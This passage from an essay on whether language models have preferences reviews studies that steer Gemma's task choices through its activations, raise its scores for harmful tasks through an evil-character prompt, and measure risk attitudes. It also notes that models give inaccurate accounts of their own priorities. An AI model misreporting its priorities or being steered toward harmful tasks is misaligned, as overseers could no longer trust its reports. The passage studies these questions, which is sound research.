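Gilg and colleagues looked for the source of such differences inside two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B. The models chose which of two tasks to carry out, and the researchers trained a simple formula to predict each task's utility from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers then steered Gemma with the resulting vector, adding it to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on the direction of steering.

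The same vector worked for other characters. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the vector's scores for harmful tasks rose above those for harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that persisted across all the characters. One might expect such a preference if a single chooser were making the choices for all of them.

This makes the role-play view more plausible, but it also shows that a character's preference can have a real cause inside the model. The evidence for such a cause is weaker for risk attitudes. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors barely carried over from one gambling task to another, whereas Gilg's formula still predicted well on topics it wasn't trained on. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether internal states alone can show that a model has a desire, so even a better vector for risk would need matching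 evidence from the model's behavior.

### Would people pass the same tests?

People fail several of these tests too, since their measured risk attitudes vary between tasks and even between repeats of the same question. They also misjudge their own preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants described their preferences to one AI agent and let another learn from their choices. They often misjudged which agent's choices would be closer to their own. So a model's inaccurate account of its priorities is not by itself a reason to say that it has none.

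Mikaelson and colleagues point out that different risk attitudes may suit different contexts, although such variation makes a benchmark less useful for predicting behaviour. It is therefore fairer to require that a person's or model's attitude change only for a reason, such as larger stakes, than to require the same attitude everywhere.

The main difference is that the human measurements have better support outside the tests. Frey and colleagues found a general factor in people's self-descriptions that lasted for months and was related to real habits such as smoking. The nearest equivalent for models is the shared order of five models in Sun and colleagues' tasks, which were all simulations. Mikaelson and colleagues say their lottery results are not guaranteed to predict how models behave as agents. The same standard applies to people, since a person's lottery answers would also give us little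 reason to speak of a general risk preference if they predicted nothing else.

Stable answers are also weaker evidence of a preference in a model than in a person. A model could produce them by calculating, by favouring a particular option label or by repeating what it has read. Few of these explanations fit a person who gives the same cautious answer to sixty reworded lotteries. An interpretationist can therefore apply the same standard to both and reach different conclusions.

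The mentalist requirement is harder to apply fairly. We assume, without testing, that outcomes matter to other people because they matter to us and other people are similar, but this reasoning is much weaker for a system so unlike us. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that their models' choices had real consequences for the models, which had to do the work they chose. A mentalist can reply that eighty temperature conversions are a burden only to something that minds doing them. Choices alone are unlikely to settle that disagreement, so anyone who makes this requirement needs to say what other evidence a model could provide.
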